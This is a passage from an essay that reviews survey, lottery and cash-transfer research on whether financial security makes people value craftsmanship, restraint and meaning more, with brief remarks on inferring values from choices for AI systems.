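The same figures also count against Inglehart. If people had no coherent values, about 38% would still choose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and be classed as materialists, because those goals are popular. A large number of materialists is therefore not evidence that materialism is a single outlook.

The types' other beliefs provide better evidence. In 1970, an average of 71% of post-materialists across the six countries approved of the student demonstrations of the time, against 16% of materialists. Random answers could not produce a gap like that, but the gap doesn't establish what the outlook is. Flanagan argued that the index mixes a preference for liberty over authority with a concern with economic security. Inglehart accepted that researchers can split it this way, but maintained that people who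 put economic security first also tend to put physical security first, which is why he combined the two.

The index is much less reliable for individuals than for groups. In a telephone survey of about 1,000 adults in Michigan, Davis and Davenport found that people's first choice depended partly on the order in which they heard the goals. In the Netherlands, van Deth interviewed the same 569 people in 1974 and 1979. Most of those who were materialists or post-materialists in 1974 were mixed in 1979. After a third round of interviews in 1985, van Deth concluded that the underlying outlook was remarkably stable and that much of the movement was noise. Noise largely cancels out in an average over thousands of people, so the surveys can compare generations reasonably well, but they are weak evidence of what any particular annotator values.

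### From survival to self-expression

Inglehart came to see post-materialism as part of a broader pattern. He and Baker used factor analysis to look for patterns in each country's average answers to a wide range of questions. One of the two main patterns was an axis running from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

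Inglehart listed how strongly each answer correlates with the survival end of the axis. The correlation is 0.87 for materialist priorities, 0.86 for the belief that men make better political leaders than women, 0.81 for rejecting foreigners or gay people as neighbours, 0.80 for never having signed a petition, and 0.56 for distrusting people in general.

Younger generations in western Europe were closer to the self-expression end of the survival/self-expression axis in every round of surveys between 1981 and 2006, and no generation moved back towards survival as it aged. Some attitudes changed quickly. In five countries, the share of people who thought homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. By 2006 the gap between the oldest and youngest generations on the post-materialist index was less than half its 1970 size, and the generations born after the war hardly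 differed. But generations still differed widely on the survival/self-expression axis, so Inglehart expected the wider shift to continue.

The axis is a less direct test of premise 1 than it may seem, because it includes answers that are not about values. Being unhappy, dissatisfied with life or in less than very good health all count towards survival. People in wealthier countries tend to be healthier, which would move those countries towards self-expression even if nobody's values were different. The correlations are also between countries, not individuals. Countries where more people distrust strangers tend to have more people who put prices first, but those need not be the same people.

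### Crisis, inflation and the latest surveys

Inglehart (2016), in *After Postmaterialism*, insisted that if security moves people towards post-materialist values, losing it should move them back. He was replying to the sociologist Robert Brym, who had treated Russia, China and the United States as counterexamples. Inglehart agreed that post-materialism had declined somewhat in the United States in recent years, and attributed this to stagnant incomes and a growing sense of threat. China's economy had grown fast, but many of its people had been raised close to subsistence, so he expected few post-materialists there until a later generation.

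Russia is the most interesting of the three cases. According to Duch and Taylor, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by about three to one in the European part of the Soviet Union in 1990. In the Russian survey that Inglehart reported in 2008, the ratio was 28 to 1. The Soviet collapse had brought falling incomes, rising crime and shorter lives for men, so the scarcity hypothesis predicts a move towards material goals. The two samples cover different territory, but a change of that size in under 20 years is too fast for generational turnover to explain. Many adults must have changed their priorities, which the socialization hypothesis would not predict.

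The financial crisis of 2008 had a similar effect on young adults in Europe. *Changes in young Europeans' values during the Global Financial Crisis* (2017) found that security and tradition became more important to them, while self-direction and pleasure became less important. The importance of power over others rose in countries that spent little on welfare and fell in those that spent a lot, which fits Inglehart's view that welfare provision shapes how secure people feel. But benevolence, meaning care for the people close to one, also became more important, so hard times do not simply make people more selfish.

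The eighth and latest wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026. In Greece, interviewers questioned 1,200 people in March and April 2025, after a debt crisis, a pandemic and a surge in the cost of living. In *World Values Survey* (2026), diaNEOsis, the Greek research organisation that ran the study, reports that 77.4% named fighting rising prices as a priority. On another list, from which people could choose two goals, 76.3% chose economic growth. Yet 53.3% chose more say at work and in the community, a post-materialist goal, compared with 42% who chose strong armed forces.

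Greek answers to other questions moved in opposite directions after 2017. The share of people who would not want gay neighbours fell from about a third to 19%, a move towards self-expression. But the share who thought university mattered more for boys than for girls doubled to 16%, and support for a strong leader unchecked by parliament or elections rose by nearly nine points to 17.7%. Results from one country cannot establish whether the long shift has reversed in general, but these suggest that the attitudes Inglehart grouped on one axis can move in different directions under pressure.

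### What the questions leave out

None of the four original goals is about craftsmanship, restraint or meaning, and a person can choose free speech and more say in government without valuing any of those three. The surveys are therefore relevant to premise 1, that what people say they value depends on their security. They are relevant to premise 2 only if we assume that craftsmanship, restraint and meaning behave like free speech.

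The longer lists come a little closer. One of the twelve goals is a society where ideas count for more than money. Another, more beautiful cities and countryside, was the one post-materialist goal that did not fit with the others, though it might have been expected to appeal to people who care how well things are made.

On the wider axis, which runs from survival to self-expression, the item closest to craftsmanship and meaning is about what people want from a job. Preferring a good income and a safe job to a feeling of accomplishment and likeable colleagues correlates at 0.74 with the survival end. That is encouraging for premise 2, although a feeling of accomplishment might come from a promotion or a big sale as easily as from craftsmanship. The item closest to restraint is recycling, which is associated with self-expression but depends partly on whether recycling is collected locally.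 The belief that children should learn to work hard, which many craftspeople would share, is associated with survival.

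## Whether craftsmanship, restraint and meaning wait for prosperity

Premise 2 is that craftsmanship, restraint and meaning each matter more to people once they are secure. The evidence differs so much between the three that each needs its own verdict. Caring about something, being able to act on it, and already having it are also easy to confuse, so a study of one can look like a study of another.

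### Doing a job well for its own sake

People confuse craftsmanship, or caring about doing a thing well for its own sake, with wanting to be admired and with a taste for handmade goods. One rough test is whether someone takes trouble over work that nobody will see. If a seamstress neatly finishes the inside of a lining that no customer will open, she can't be doing it for admiration. A banker who wears only hand-stitched shirts enjoys other people's craftsmanship but may still be careless at work. Handmade goods cost more, so richer people buy more of them, but those purchases are weak evidence of how anyone feels about their own work.

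In *The Instinct of Workmanship and the Irksomeness of Labor* (1898), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that nearly everyone has an "instinct of workmanship", a liking for useful, effective work and a dislike of waste. He thought this instinct was far older than prosperity, because early human groups survived by making things together and evolution favoured people who took an interest in the work. Dislike of labour, he argued, came later, when tools had made people productive enough for others to live by plunder. Fighting brought honour, everyday work fell to people without power, and labour became shameful partly because the poor did it. If Veblen was right, wealth tends to spoil this value.

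Veblen offered almost no data for this history. He also partly conceded premise 2, because he thought people speak up for good work "when not harassed with the strain of overwork". That is close to the hidden-value reading, with time as the scarce resource. The instinct he described is also a preference for efficiency, which is not quite craftsmanship. Someone guided by it might regard the seamstress's neat lining as wasted effort.

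The sociologist Richard Sennett has a definition closer to the one used here. *The Troubled Craftsman* (Sennett, 2017), an extract from his 2008 book *The Craftsman*, describes three people who give something up for the sake of their work. A carpenter might sell more furniture if he worked faster. A laboratory technician tries to work out why an injection went wrong, when she could have left the problem to her boss. A conductor keeps rehearsing the strings as overtime approaches, although the orchestra would be more likely to rehire him if he watched the clock.

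Sennett considers craftsmanship "an enduring, basic human impulse", as quoted in the University of Chicago Magazine, and his examples go back to the brickmakers of ancient Rome, according to Goodbooks' *The Craftsman*. He says society gets in the way of this impulse, partly by treating pride in one's work as a luxury. He also describes obstacles besides poverty. He found that few technicians in the new economy expected any reward for doing a good job for its own sake, even though their jobs were skilled and demanding.

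Sennett also cites a common estimate that mastering a craft takes about 10,000 hours, and argues that people think and feel most deeply about their work once they do it well. If so, caring about a craft may depend more on practice than on money. Someone who sews 40 hours a week for a living reaches 10,000 hours in about five years, while a comfortable hobbyist who sews for five hours every weekend needs about 40 years. But people have to keep learning as they practice. Sennett says that what they repeat should change as their skill grows, and a seamstress who sews 20 plain shirts a day may learn very little after the first few months.

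Large surveys rarely ask about craftsmanship itself. The nearest substitute is how much people value interesting work compared with pay. *Job Preferences in Comparative Perspective 1989–2015* (Esser and Lindh, 2018) analysed how 43,179 people of working age in 19 rich democracies rated the importance of eight qualities in choosing a job. An interesting job was important or very important to 95% of them, a secure job to 94%, and a high income to 75%. Esser and Lindh did not look for causes of the preference for interesting work because it was so widespread and changed so little between 1989 and 2015.

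Esser and Lindh did look for the causes of another preference, for the external rewards of security, pay and promotion. If insecurity pushes people towards these rewards, unemployed people should rate them higher than full-time workers do. Unemployed people rated them slightly lower, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Esser and Lindh suggest that some people may cope with losing a job by caring less about what it provided. People in richer countries also rated these rewards a little lower, but that link was no longer statistically significant once Esser and Lindh accounted for income inequality.

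In an earlier study of 8,192 people in the labour forces of seven countries, Harpaz found that interesting work and good pay were the two leading goals at every organisational level. Managers earn much more than cleaners, so this is some evidence that wanting interesting work doesn't depend on being well paid.

However, interesting work is an imperfect stand-in for craftsmanship, since a detective can be fascinated by a case and still write it up badly. Esser and Lindh also had no data on poor countries and did not compare people by personal income. When people rate each quality separately, they can call everything important without giving anything up.

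Inglehart's question about jobs made people choose, and people in countries with survival values put pay and safety first more often. In a 2023 Pew survey in the United States, reported by Quartz, workers on lower incomes were more likely to see their job as a way to pay the bills, although that may describe their jobs as much as their values.

These results are easy to reconcile if most people want interesting work whatever their income, but insecure people more often put pay first when they can't have both. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for craftsmanship in a modest form. Poverty probably makes good work harder to do, and may lead people to value it less relative to money. There is little sign that people start to care about good work only after they become secure, so the new-value reading looks the weakest of the three.

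### Having less by choice

Restraint is choosing to make, own or use less than one could, because one thinks less is enough, or better. Suppose two people each own two coats, but one can't afford a third and the other could buy ten. A shop's sales records would look the same for both, but only the second person's coats are evidence of restraint.

Saving is also different from valuing restraint. Someone who goes without a coat this winter to buy a car next year is postponing consumption, and may want more possessions than any of their neighbors. Self-control is an ability, which people can lack even when they value restraint highly. Someone who has broken four diets may care more about limiting what they eat than a thin person who has never thought about it.

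The definition can mislead anyone testing premise 2. People can only turn down what they could have had, so richer people have more chances to show restraint, and more of them may show it even if they value it no more than poor people do. Poor people have some chances too, and many fast for religious reasons when there is food in the house.

In *Voluntary Simplicity*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (2004) presents restraint as a choice for people who are already secure. Drawing on Maslow, he says the choice faces a successful corporate lawyer rather than a homeless person. Shaw and Newholm (2002) summarise his account of downshifting, the mildest form of voluntary simplicity. Downshifters use some things that might otherwise look like signs of poverty, and may work somewhat fewer hours in well-paid jobs.

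Such people exist, and they show that security and restraint can go together, but not that security produces restraint. They chose this life, and most people who could afford the same choice don't make it. Richer households generally spend more than poorer ones, on bigger houses and longer flights. A defender of premise 2 could reply that rich people do value restraint more than poorer people do, but value everything else they want even more. That is possible, but then their behaviour is poor evidence that they value restraint more.

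In *The Challenge of Affluence*, the economic historian Avner Offer (2006) argues nearly the opposite of Etzioni's view: affluence breeds impatience, which undermines well-being. He defines affluence as "a relentless flow of new and cheaper opportunities" (quoted in Vander Weyer's 2006 review, *Trying times on Easy Street*). People slowly learn to resist a temptation by forming habits and rules. If new temptations arrive faster than the habits can form, self-control declines, even among the rich.

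Another review, *There's less pleasure in the easy life* (Davies, 2006), gives Offer's example of a student who must choose between revising and going out with friends. Her university helps her stay in by setting expectations, offering prizes and imposing penalties, which Offer calls commitment devices. Better-off families usually have more of these devices, including savings accounts and parents who teach their children to save. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, the psychologist Barry Schwartz adds that people once relied on the state, the church and nosy neighbours to restrain them, and that these now have a much weaker hold.

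Much of Offer's case rests on body weight. By the time he wrote, about two thirds of American men and more than 60% of American women were overweight, although the dangers were well known and healthy food was increasingly easy to get. He attributed this to food becoming cheap and plentiful faster than people could adapt.

His own later research complicates that. *Obesity under Affluence Varies by Welfare Regimes* (Offer, Pechey and Ulijaszek, 2010) pooled 96 surveys of body weight from 11 affluent countries. After adjusting for how and when the data were collected, the researchers found that obesity averaged about 26% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and 19% in the other seven. They compared two explanations: the arrival of cheap fast food, and the stress of economic insecurity, which may lead people to overeat. They scored economic security from 0 to 100, based on protection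 against unemployment, illness, poverty in old age and poverty among single parents. A score ten points higher went with an obesity rate nearly three percentage points lower. Overall, insecurity was almost twice as powerful a predictor as fast food.

These are comparisons between countries, so they cannot show that the insecure people are the ones who gain weight. But they do distinguish affluence from security, which premise 2 conflates. Affluence puts more temptations in front of people, while security protects them from losing what they have, and a country can have plenty of one and little of the other. If Offer's earlier and later arguments are both right, people would find restraint easiest in a secure society that was not full of cheap temptations.

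Falk and colleagues measured patience around the world and reported in 2018 that people in richer countries were more patient on average. But patience may have helped those countries grow rich, and a patient person may just be saving for a bigger house.

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, and one option is "thrift, saving money and things". In 1996 Granato, Inglehart and Leblang combined this answer with others and found that economies had grown faster between 1960 and 1989 in countries where people stressed thrift and determination over obedience and religious faith. This suggests that thrift can come before prosperity and help to produce it, but they measured values late in that period, so the growth may have shaped the values.

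Even with better timing, the thrift question could not test premise 2, because it doesn't record why people think children should learn to save. A millionaire who chooses thrift because she thinks her children own too much is clearly expressing restraint, but a father who chooses it because he runs out of money before the end of every month may not be.

### Environmental concern among rich and poor

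People who worry about the environment often want everyone to consume less, so researchers have sometimes treated environmental concern as evidence about restraint. Inglehart saw this concern as part of the shift towards post-materialist values. In 1995 he compared 43 societies and found especially strong support for environmental protection in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, where post-materialists were common. But he also found strong support in countries with severe pollution, many of them fairly poor, and concluded that concern could come from people's values or from the dirty air and water around them.

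Dunlap and Mertig went further the same year. Using a 1992 Gallup survey of 24 countries, they found that on many measures, people in poor countries were at least as concerned about the environment as people in rich ones. If so, people don't have to meet their other needs before they care about the environment.

Some poor people have also taken risks to protect the environment. In the Chipko movement of the 1970s, villagers in the Indian Himalayas, many of them women, hugged trees to stop contractors from felling them. Guha and Martinez-Alier call this the environmentalism of the poor, and argue that such movements defend the forests, water and soil that people depend on to meet their material needs.

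On the other side, Franzen and Meyer reported in 2010 that both richer countries and richer individuals were more concerned about the environment, but their measure combined worry with willingness to pay higher prices and taxes. Richer people can more easily afford those, so a farmer who rejects a green tax may be just as worried about the river as a lawyer who accepts it.

The dispute is limited evidence about restraint, because caring about a forest is different from wanting less. The Himalayan villagers wanted to keep using theirs. If they also took only as much wood as would grow back, they were showing restraint without being rich.

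Restraint is therefore the weakest support for premise 2. There is no good evidence that people generally value restraint more as they become secure. Security does give people more opportunity to live with less than they could have, and it may make self-control easier, but affluence may well make restraint harder to practise.

### Having meaning, looking for it and putting it first

In premise 2, meaning is the sense that what one does is worthwhile, though psychologists usually ask about a person's life as a whole. Catapano, Quoidbach and colleagues (2022) describe it as experiencing one's life as having value, purpose and coherence, and distinguish it from happiness, which is more about enjoyment and feeling good. A nurse near the end of a terrible night shift may find the work very meaningful without enjoying it at all.

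Having meaning in life, looking for it, and putting it ahead of money are three different things. For example, a monk may have so much meaning that he no longer looks for it, while a rich man who has just retired may look for it and find none. Premise 2 is about how much weight people give to meaning, which is closest to putting it ahead of money, but the best-known study measured how many people have it.

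In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) found that people in poor nations were more likely to report meaning in their lives than people in rich nations, who were much more satisfied with their lives. The study covered 132 nations. Its data came from the 2007 Gallup World Poll, which had more than 140,000 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. Interviewers asked participants, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

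Oishi and Diener traced part of the difference to religion. People in poorer nations were more religious, and religiosity still helped explain the result after they adjusted for education, birth rates and individualism. They suggested that religion helps people connect everyday experiences into a coherent whole and make sense of extreme hardship. This fits Maslow's view of religion as partly a source of safety.

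The finding is about nations, and the pattern within a nation can go the other way. In a hypothetical example, 96% of rich people and 92% of poor people in a poor, religious country say their lives have meaning, compared with 88% and 78% in a rich, secular country. Rich people are more likely than poor people to report meaning within each country, but people in the poor country are more likely to report it overall. The pattern within countries may also hold for work in the United States, where 62% of workers told YouGov that their jobs make a meaningful contribution to the world, and those from higher-income families were more likely to say so.

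The Global Flourishing Study, which covers more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories, has found a similar pattern. In its first results, published by VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues in 2025, richer countries tended to do better on financial security and worse on meaning. The study used different questions and far fewer countries than Oishi and Diener's, so it supports their result but does not exactly replicate it. Catapano and colleagues found that meaning was more closely linked to happiness among people with less money, which would be surprising if poor people set meaning aside until they were better off.

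This evidence seriously challenges premise 2. If poor people were too busy surviving to care about meaning, we would expect fewer of them to have it. But it doesn't refute the premise, because people often stress what they lack and say little about what they have, even if they would miss it badly. A devout farmer who has never doubted the purpose of her life may not mention meaning when an interviewer asks about her priorities, while a secular accountant with a large pension may put it at the top of his list.

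If meaning becomes scarce as countries grow rich and less religious, Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis would predict that rich people stress it more. Premise 2 would then be true, but for a reason its defenders may not like. The accountant would be trying to regain something the farmer already had, so his concern with meaning would not show that he had reached a higher stage of life.

To find out how much people value meaning, researchers have to see what they would give up for it. The evidence here comes mostly from jobs. According to the University of Illinois, Ward's 2023 study found that people preferred higher pay to more meaningful work. Ward suggested that people might choose differently if they had guaranteed health care or a better safety net, which is very close to premise 2. The data don't support that suggestion so far, because the preference for pay held at higher incomes too.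 But it could still be right, since a high income doesn't guarantee security. A well-paid worker who loses their job can also lose their house.

*Work meaning and fair wages* (2025) points to the same conclusion. In this survey experiment, researchers asked representative samples of people in the Netherlands and Germany to choose between jobs that differed in how much they benefited others. Only a minority would accept a lower wage for a job that did more good. On average, people would give up some pay for meaning, but much less than for flexibility. Both countries are rich and have strong welfare states, so if security were enough to make people put meaning ahead of money, we might expect to see it there.

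Esser and Lindh offer some support for premise 2. They combined people's ratings of two job qualities, being useful to society and helping others, which together come fairly close to meaning. Ratings were no higher in richer countries than in poorer ones, but within countries they rose slightly as national income grew. Prosperity may have caused that rise, or something else that changed over the same years may have. Everyone in the study lived in a rich democracy, so the results don't show what happens when people leave real poverty.

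Premise 2 looks wrong about meaning if it says that people turn to meaning only after their material needs are met. Very many poor people already have it, often through religion. It remains unclear whether security leads people to put meaning first, though the studies of pay suggest that any such effect is small. A developer who wants an AI system to learn about meaning would have good reason to ask poor and religious people, because they may know more about it than materially secure people do.

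## Whether more money changes what people value

Most of the evidence so far compares people or countries that already differ in wealth. These comparisons can show that secure people tend to have different values, but premise 1 also requires that security cause the difference.

Suppose a survey finds that well-paid people are more likely than poor people to think that hard work leads to success. Money may have changed their minds, since people like to believe they earned what they have. But people who already believed in hard work may have worked harder and earned more, or their parents may have passed on both the belief and the money. Unless the money itself changed their minds, giving a poor person a fortune would not change that person's belief.

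A correlation can also hide a real effect of money on values. A potter who cares more about her craft than her income may stay poor as a result. If many people are like her, surveys will show that many poor people value craftsmanship, even if financial security would make everyone else value it more.

Researchers can adjust for differences such as schooling or age only if they have measured them. When a lottery decides who gets money, winners and losers are alike on average beforehand, even in ways nobody measured. If their values later differ by more than luck could explain, the money is the likely cause.

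### Values as luxury goods

To economists, a luxury good is something that takes up a growing share of people's spending as they get richer. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that values work this way in politics. In their model, a voter's satisfaction with a party's programme is

U = [1 − w(y)] × M + w(y) × P

Here M is how well the programme serves the voter's material interests, and P is how well it fits the voter's values. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with income, y. It depends on absolute rather than relative income, so if everyone's income doubled, everyone would put more weight on values.

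In an invented example, party A scores 10 on a voter's material interests and 0 on her values, while party B scores 4 and 10. If she gives material interests a weight of 0.7 and values a weight of 0.3, A totals 7 and B totals 5.8, so she votes for A. If she grows richer and both weights become 0.5, A totals 5 and B totals 7. She switches to B because her values now count for more, even though neither party's scores on interests or values have changed.

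Enke and colleagues stress that they are not claiming the poor have "weaker" values. Income is also only weakly related to which values people hold. Its correlation with moral conservatism was −0.04 in one large American dataset and 0.06 in another.

A survey of 1,198 US voters on Prolific, an online platform, tested the model's main assumption. Each voter gave an opinion on five economic issues, such as health care and taxes on the rich, and five social issues, such as abortion and immigration. The voters then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would affect their choice of candidate. Going from the lowest income category (under $10,000 a year) to the highest ($150,000 or more) raised the weight on each social issue by 1.1 points, or 13%, from 8.4.

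The difference is small. The richest voters gave the five social issues about 47 points in total, compared with 42 from the poorest, so both groups gave more than half their points to economic issues. Religion made a bigger difference, with the most religious voters giving each social issue about 3 points more than the least religious.

The line between values and material interests is also blurry. A well-insured nurse may put 30 points on health care because she thinks everyone deserves medical treatment, but the survey counts health care as economic. If poor voters care about health care partly for reasons like hers, the survey understates how much weight they put on values.

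Votes show a similar pattern. Among people in the top third of incomes in one of the American datasets, the most morally conservative were 60 percentage points more likely to vote Republican than the least conservative. In the bottom third, the gap was 46 points. Values therefore predicted votes better among richer people, but still predicted them quite well among poorer people.

All this evidence is correlational, as Enke and colleagues say. The survey result held after they adjusted for age, sex, religiosity and having a degree, but they could not adjust for everything that might make someone both rich and interested in social issues, such as growing up around people who argued about politics.

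Even if income is the cause, the model fits two of the three readings, because Enke and colleagues take no position on why the weight rises. An extra $100 may matter less to someone who has plenty. A poor voter could then say today how she would vote if she were rich, which is the hidden-value reading. Or years of comfort may gradually change how much she cares about money compared with her values, which is the changed-weight reading. The new-value reading fits less well, because poor voters in the model already have the values in question.

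Enke and colleagues also describe an opposing effect. Richer people have more money for the government to tax, so economic policy matters more to them in absolute terms. Studies of lottery winners suggest this effect is real.

### Lottery winners in Sweden and Britain

*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) studied the political views of players of two Swedish lotteries. In one, scratch-card players who qualified for a television show scratched a second ticket there, worth between $7,000 and $700,000, or won monthly payments lasting 10 to 50 years. Luck decided the amount, so the researchers could compare people who won a lot with people who won less. In the other lottery, they compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had bought the same number of tickets that month.

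In 2016, Sweden's national statistics agency sent these lottery players a survey that did not mention lotteries, and 3,362 responded. Their draws had taken place 5 to 22 years earlier, which is long enough for their values to change.

Brännlund and colleagues also checked how the same attitudes varied with ordinary income among people who had won little. To compare prizes with income, they converted the prizes into a yearly income over 20 years. The table shows how much each attitude changes with an extra $10,000 a year, measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary.

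| Attitude | Effect of winning | Link with ordinary income |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.002 | 0.062 |
| Belief that hard work brings success | −0.047 | 0.042 |
| Leniency about morally doubtful behaviour | 0.008 | 0.013 |

Swedes with higher incomes believed more strongly in hard work, but winning money did not strengthen that belief and may have weakened it slightly. Someone who saw only the correlation with income might have wrongly concluded that wealth makes people believe in hard work.

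The only clear effect of winning was greater opposition to taxes on wealth, property and inheritances. A 2006 study by Doherty, Gerber and Green had also found greater opposition to estate taxes among about 340 American lottery winners. This need not mean that winners' values changed, because people who had always wanted to keep their own money now had more of it to lose. Someone who had won $100,000 would have paid up to $803 a year if Sweden had brought back its old wealth tax.

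That is some evidence against the idea that security makes people care less about money. The winners were also no less likely than others to think that money matters for happiness.

Winning had no detectable effect on moral values, but the study measured those values narrowly. The researchers asked seven questions about whether various kinds of behaviour are morally defensible, because they wanted to know whether people who could suddenly afford more vices would start to excuse them. They did not ask about craftsmanship or meaning. The closest they came to asking about restraint was two questions about environmental policy, and winning had no detectable effect on those answers either.

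The study makes a large change unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, which moves a household up by less than a tenth of the income distribution. A $400,000 prize is roughly equivalent to the difference in pay between a Swedish nurse and a doctor. If effects grow in proportion to the prize, the study's margin of error implies that winning $400,000 changed these moral views by at most about 0.14 standard deviations.

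The survey took place long after the winners received their prizes, which they gradually spent. After ten years, only about a fifth of the money still showed up in official records of their wealth, though this is an underestimate because the records leave out things like cars. If money changes people's priorities only while they have it, some of the effect could have worn off before the survey. But if years of security give people new values, those values should have lasted. The Swedish results therefore count more against the new-value reading than against the changed-weight reading, at least for the attitudes in the survey.

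Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, reported a much stronger effect in Britain, using a survey that questioned the same people every year. Among people who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18% of those who won more than £500 switched to the party, compared with 13% of those who won nothing. Winners also became more sympathetic to the idea that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Powdthavee and Oswald take this as evidence that people vote partly out of self-interest.

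It is hard to see why £500 would have such an effect, since it doesn't make anyone secure and barely changes what a person stands to gain from lower taxes. The main analysis uses only 541 wins of £500 or more, and the survey did not record how many tickets people bought. Powdthavee and Oswald compared people with themselves in other years, which removes the influence of a stable personality. They also found that supporting the Conservatives in one year did not predict bigger winnings in the next. But someone might have started gambling and voting Conservative in the same year after making new friends who did both.

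Brännlund and colleagues calculate that the British effects are orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary link between income and political views. If the British estimates were right, a modest lottery win would change a person's politics more than a lifetime of higher pay. The Swedish study is more believable because it has far larger prizes and better information about who played.

### A thousand dollars a month

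Few of the Swedish winners were probably desperate for money, so a trial of poorer people by the research organisation OpenResearch is a better test of premise 1. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which two nonprofits gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison, and the amounts were assigned at random. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payments raised it by around 40%.

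People who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less per week than the others and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Yet the payments also raised their scores on an index of the intrinsic value of work by 2%, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes towards work. The index combines answers to questions such as whether work is a duty to society and whether people who don't work become lazy. Recipients also became more likely to say that adults should have to work to get government health insurance.

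A system using only working hours would have inferred that these people valued work less. OpenResearch's explanation is that the money let them choose work that better suited their goals and families. That is plausible, but the 2% change is small, and *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), a paper on the same trial, refers only to "some evidence" for it.

The index also doesn't measure craftsmanship, since a careless plumber can sincerely believe that work is a duty. In Inglehart's surveys, the belief that children should learn to work hard correlated with survival values, so if recipients' attitudes moved at all on his axis, they may have moved toward survival values, the opposite of what he would expect.

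OpenResearch's interviews suggest why the cash might have had this effect. Many of the recipients who found jobs during the trial had wanted to support themselves from the start. They said the payments helped, but attributed their success mainly to their own work ethic, and came to admire hard work even more.

One of them, whom OpenResearch calls Kenzie, had been earning money by painting murals and customising tennis shoes. She wanted a job that was "dignified in work and in pay". The payments helped her take a class on cryptocurrency and study for an insurance licence, and by the end she had a formal job with prospects. One interview proves little, and she may have kept painting. But if premise 2 were true, we would expect more people to leave work like insurance for work like painting murals once they had money.

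Another recipient, Lisa, used the payments to take a job with lower pay and better opportunities for growth, which she said she could not have afforded otherwise. This clearly fits the hidden-value reading, because she already wanted such a job and the money let her take it. But she wanted a chance to advance, which is different from wanting meaning or good workmanship.

### Looking for meaningful work

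In the trial's most direct test of premise 2, Vivalt and colleagues asked 967 people who were looking for work what a job would need to have before they would take it. In the comparison group, 70% said it would have to be interesting or meaningful. The payments raised that share by 6 percentage points but hardly changed the shares who insisted on high income potential or secure earnings.

This is what the changed-weight reading predicts, but Vivalt and colleagues tested so many outcomes that some differences would look significant by chance. After the standard correction for this, the 6-point rise was no longer statistically significant.

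The question also went only to job seekers, and the payments made people more likely to look for a job. If some recipients started looking only because they could now afford to be choosy, the job seekers among recipients would be choosier on average, even if the money hadn't changed what anyone valued in a job.

Vivalt and colleagues asked in detail about pay, training, schedules and daily working life, and found no overall improvement in job quality among recipients, whose work was no less boring than other people's and no better suited to their skills. If many recipients had wanted more interesting work and lacked only the money to wait for it, we might expect at least a small change.

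However, a monthly payment does not create interesting jobs, and someone without a degree may be unable to find one no matter how much she wants it. The extra leisure is just as hard to interpret, since some people may have spent it practicing a craft and others watching television.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the payments also left recipients' political preferences largely unchanged, although people with higher incomes are usually more conservative on economic issues. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political and social attitudes says this suggests that many political beliefs form early in life and persist.

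One exception was that recipients felt slightly warmer towards other racial groups, by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also felt warmer towards their own racial group. OpenResearch suggests that the money put people in a better mood, which would explain both changes. The greater warmth towards other groups therefore may not support Inglehart, who counted rejecting outsiders among survival values.

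Another difficulty is that the money may not have made people feel secure for long. Recipients' well-being improved in the first year, then fell back to the comparison group's level. Their stress, access to food and feelings about their finances followed a similar pattern. Three years of payments with a known end date may never have produced security in Inglehart's sense. Most recipients also saved too little to have a large cushion after the payments ended.

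### Windfalls in adulthood

The Swedish players had slightly higher incomes than other Swedes of the same age and sex and lived in a country with a generous welfare state, so most were probably secure in Inglehart's sense before they won. In Enke and colleagues' model, the weight on values rises fastest at low incomes and then levels off, so extra money should make less difference to people like these. The Swedish results are therefore good evidence about what happens when comfortable people become richer, but much weaker evidence about people leaving poverty.

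The prize winners and the American trial's recipients were also adults. If the socialization hypothesis is right and people largely form their values while growing up, a prize at 45 comes too late to test whether security shapes those values.

Some evidence suggests that money affects children differently from adults. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) studied families who received payments after a casino opened on a Native American reservation. Children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, but the payments had no effect on whether their parents voted.

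Brännlund and colleagues looked for a similar effect on voting among more than 90,000 children of Swedish lottery players and found none. Most of the Swedish families were not poor, so the two results would be consistent if extra money in childhood matters mainly for poor children. Neither study measured what the children cared about, though, and people can start voting without changing their values.

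### One rich household in a poor town

A windfall also changes one household's circumstances but not its neighbours'. If the imaginary seamstress won enough to live on for life, her friends would still sew by the piece, the shops would still want plain shirts, and nobody she knows would notice a hand-finished buttonhole. If the whole town became financially secure, some of her neighbours might take up fine sewing, start a class and argue about stitches. She might come to love fine sewing through their company, though she would never have done so alone.

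The town could also go another way. Once everyone had money, her neighbours might compete over houses and holidays, and she might join in.

None of these studies can show which is more likely. The American trial spread its recipients across 19 counties, so they lived among people who were not receiving $1,000 a month, and the Swedish winners lived among people who had won nothing. This limitation matters most for the worry about a whole society that must work to live. Researchers can study that only by comparing whole societies or generations, as Inglehart did, but which of those became rich was not random.

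## What a learner can infer from choices made on a tight budget

Developers often infer people's values from the choices those people make. Premise 4 is that current methods miss security-dependent values when the people choosing are short of money. A small model of the imaginary seamstress shows when this would happen.

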